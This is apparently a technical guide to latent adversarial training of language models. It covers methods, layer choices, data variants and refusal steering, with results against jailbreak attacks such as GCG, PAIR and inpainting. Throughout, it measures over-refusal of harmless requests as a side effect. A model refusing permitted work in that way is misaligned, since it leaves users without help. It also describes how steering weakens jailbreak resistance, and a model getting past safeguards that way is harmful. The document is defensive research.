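Yi and colleagues present the fall from 29.2% to 26.2% on Llama-3-8B as an improvement over the best adversarial-training baseline, but the difference is 34 refusals instead of 38, which could easily be chance. In the experiment that removes the correction, they report 36.2% for the same model, which would make LATPC worse than ReFAT. LATPC was clearly worse on Gemma-7B.

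The correction lowered refusals by 15 to 38 percentage points. But its classifier is trained on only two kinds of harmless prompt, so a harmful prompt may trigger it too. On Mistral-7B, adding the correction raised the adaptive attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. On Llama-3-8B the rate fell from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is surprising because the correction is designed to make the model refuse less. The correction may happen to disrupt that attack's template, in which case a modified attack could succeed again.

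### Choosing the layers and tokens

A developer can also reduce the side effects by perturbing fewer layers. Perturbations at several layers add up, so halving the radius is a reasonable starting point when going from one layer to four. Otherwise, the larger combined perturbation would cause part of any increase in side effects.

He et al. searched over the layer and radius for LAT on film-review classifiers. They got the best results at layer 4 with ε = 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 8 with ε = 1.5 for Qwen-2.5-3B, and at layer 4 with ε = 0.5 for Pythia-1.4B. Each layer is in the first quarter of its model. GCG's success rate on Llama fell from 97% to 2%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98% to 95%.

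Their more economical method, LAT-ReFT, freezes the model and trains a small correction to the activations at one layer. With h for the activation vector, the correction is

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The correction can change h only along the 64 directions defined by the rows of R. W and b determine the new values along those directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, this adds trainable parameters equal to 0.0066% of the full model's parameter count.

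When He and colleagues corrected only the last token of each text in Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time. Correcting the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26% without changing ordinary accuracy. Corrections in the last layers were much less effective than those in early or middle layers, probably because the perturbation had already spread to other positions and few layers remained to repair the damage.

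On Llama-3.1-8B, LAT-ReFT kept the original 98% accuracy, but GCG succeeded against it 15% of the time, compared with 2% for full LAT. LAT-ReFT also used a smaller radius and a weaker adversary than full LAT, so the result doesn't show that the correction would make the side effects of full LAT's radius acceptable.

These models only choose between two labels, so they can't show over-refusal or lost fluency. GCG attacks them mainly through tokens at the end of the text. A developer of a chat model could reasonably begin with the early and middle layers, but would have to test over-refusal and fluency separately.

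### Training on more varied harmful prompts

A developer can train on a wider range of harmful prompts instead of making the adversary stronger. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training fails on simple rewordings because its harmful prompts cover too little of the language people might use. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates new prompts and then perturbs their embeddings as CAT does.

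DAT uses a diffusion language model, which fills in missing text in any order. Hu and colleagues fix the start of a harmful answer and have the diffusion model write prompts that could have led to it. They generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, then keep the 16 that best elicit harmful answers from the model they want to protect.

Their comparison includes MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025), which combines perturbed embeddings with attacks on the text. The "inpainting" attack uses prompts from the same kind of diffusion model as DAT's training data. The last column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded.

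| Model and training | XSTest requests answered | MMLU | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 66.0% | 63.8 | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 46.4% | 63.7 | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 45.6% | 61.2 | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B, new prompts only | 53.6% | 64.4 | 20% | 13% | 23% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 46.4% | 63.9 | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% |
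| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 74.8% | 78.9 | 92% | 45% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 54.4% | 78.7 | 9% | 14% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 38.8% | 77.8 | 5% | 2% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 46.4% | 77.3 | 5% | 0% | 14% | 18% |

On Llama-3-8B, DAT had the same XSTest compliance as CAT and was far more robust overall. The improvement comes mostly from the inpainting attack, where DAT has an advantage because it trained on similar prompts. Against GCG, it did slightly worse than CAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT's XSTest compliance was 8 percentage points lower than CAT's, so the better data came with more over-refusal on that model.

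The run with new prompts but no perturbations lowered XSTest compliance from 66.0% to 53.6%, and adding the adversary lowered it to 46.4%. Nearly two-thirds of the loss on this model therefore appeared without any perturbation, and a smaller radius could not have prevented that part.

Hu and colleagues also plot XSTest compliance against the share of inpainting prompts resisted for Llama-3-8B, varying the weight on the KL penalty and the number of attack steps. DAT's curve lies above those of CAT and MixAT at every setting they tried. When tuned to answer almost as many XSTest requests as the original model, DAT is still about as robust as the earlier methods. That is a low standard, since CAT in the table resists only 12% of inpainting prompts and MixAT 23%.

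These curves don't show the effect of ε, which Hu and colleagues set to 10 million so that it would never limit the adversary. Instead, the number and length of the attack steps determine the perturbation's norm. If they kept the sign-based steps of the original CAT, 20 steps of 0.1 could move a token in Llama-3-8B by up to 128. They don't report the actual norm, and the curves mix changes in attack steps with changes in the KL weight.

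Robustness also depends on the quality of the new prompts. With compliance held equal, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour gave 78% robustness to inpainting, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Increasing the number of effective prompts from 1 to 16 lowered the attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%. More varied prompts may therefore let a developer meet a safety target with a smaller radius, which is often more useful than reducing the side effects of a larger one.

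### Training on personality statements

Le et al. and Merzouk et al. apply LAT to 66 statements from personality questionnaires instead of harmful requests. Given a statement such as "I insult people", the model learns to reply "I do not agree with this statement" while an adversary pushes it toward agreeing. The perturbation balls then surround personality statements, so they are less likely to contain the harmless requests that people actually make.

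The reduction in data depends on which examples are counted. Merzouk and colleagues claim a 75-fold reduction by comparing their 66 statements with LAT's 4,947 harmful prompts. Le and colleagues also count the harmless conversations and claim a reduction of more than 1,000-fold. Their training takes 5 to 10 minutes, about a ninth of the time they report for LAT.

On Llama-3-8B, Le and colleagues' more useful version scored 0.737 on GSM8K, close to the original model's score and well above that of their LAT baseline. The highest success rate of any attack against it was 6%, the same as for LAT. On Llama-2-7B, the method preserved the model's abilities but provided little protection. GCG's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%.

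Merzouk and colleagues perturb the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a radius of 6. They use no benign loss and instead stop training early, at step 30 for Qwen3-8B, after which the model began to lose ability. The trained model refused 66% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% for LAT. In Le and colleagues' paper, the trait-trained model refused 97.3%. The difference could be due to the model tested or the choice of statements. Merzouk and colleagues train only on undesirable traits, while Le and colleagues use mostly desirable ones.

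Merzouk and colleagues also trained models with reversed, shuffled or irrelevant statements. These models eventually resisted harmful requests too, but only after severe losses of general ability. Models trained with the original statements kept much more ability at the same level of safety, which suggests that the content of the statements matters.

### Repairing refusals after training

A developer whose robust model refuses too much might try to correct it without retraining. Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods for this purpose, one of which removes a direction associated with false refusals instead of adding a vector. They set up all five to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

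On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the method that removes a direction raised compliance with OR-Bench's hard prompts from 43% to 100%. The model's safety score on plain harmful requests fell from 97% to 94%. When Goyal and Daumé put jailbreak text in front of the same requests, the score fell from 55% to 30%. Across four models and five methods, steering changed safety on plain requests by −10 to +5 percentage points, but lowered safety under jailbreaks by 5 to 30 points.

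We would expect this from the geometry. Suppose training has given a model an enforced margin of 6 along some direction, and steering moves every prompt by 2 along that direction, toward compliance. The model still refuses plain harmful requests, but a jailbreak now needs to move them only 4 further. The developer has given up a third of the margin the larger radius was meant to provide.

Goyal and Daumé tested ordinary chat models, so the loss might be different after LAT. It could be larger if LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions, as Abbas and colleagues found. Either way, the developer has to repeat the jailbreak tests on the steered model, because plain harmful requests won't reveal the problem.

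### Common failures and what to try first

The remedies in this table follow mostly from how the training works, since few controlled experiments have compared them.

| Symptom | Likely causes | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses most harmless requests | Perturbed harmful prompts overlap with harmless ones, or the benign data contains no requests that sound dangerous | Add such requests to the benign data and use a KL penalty; if refusals continue, reduce the radius |
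| The model refuses commands but answers the same requests when phrased politely | The harmful training prompts share one grammatical form, or training has gone on too long | Vary the wording of both harmful and harmless prompts, then train for fewer steps |
| The model writes incoherent or repetitive text | The away loss keeps lowering the probability of ordinary words, or the perturbation is too strong | Restore the loss cut-off or lower the weight on the away loss |
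| The training loss swings widely or keeps rising | Perturbations at several layers add up, or the adversary is too strong from the first step | Lower the radius at each layer and raise it gradually during training |
| A larger ε changes nothing | The adversary stops before it reaches the limit | Record the reached norm and lengthen the attack steps in proportion to ε |
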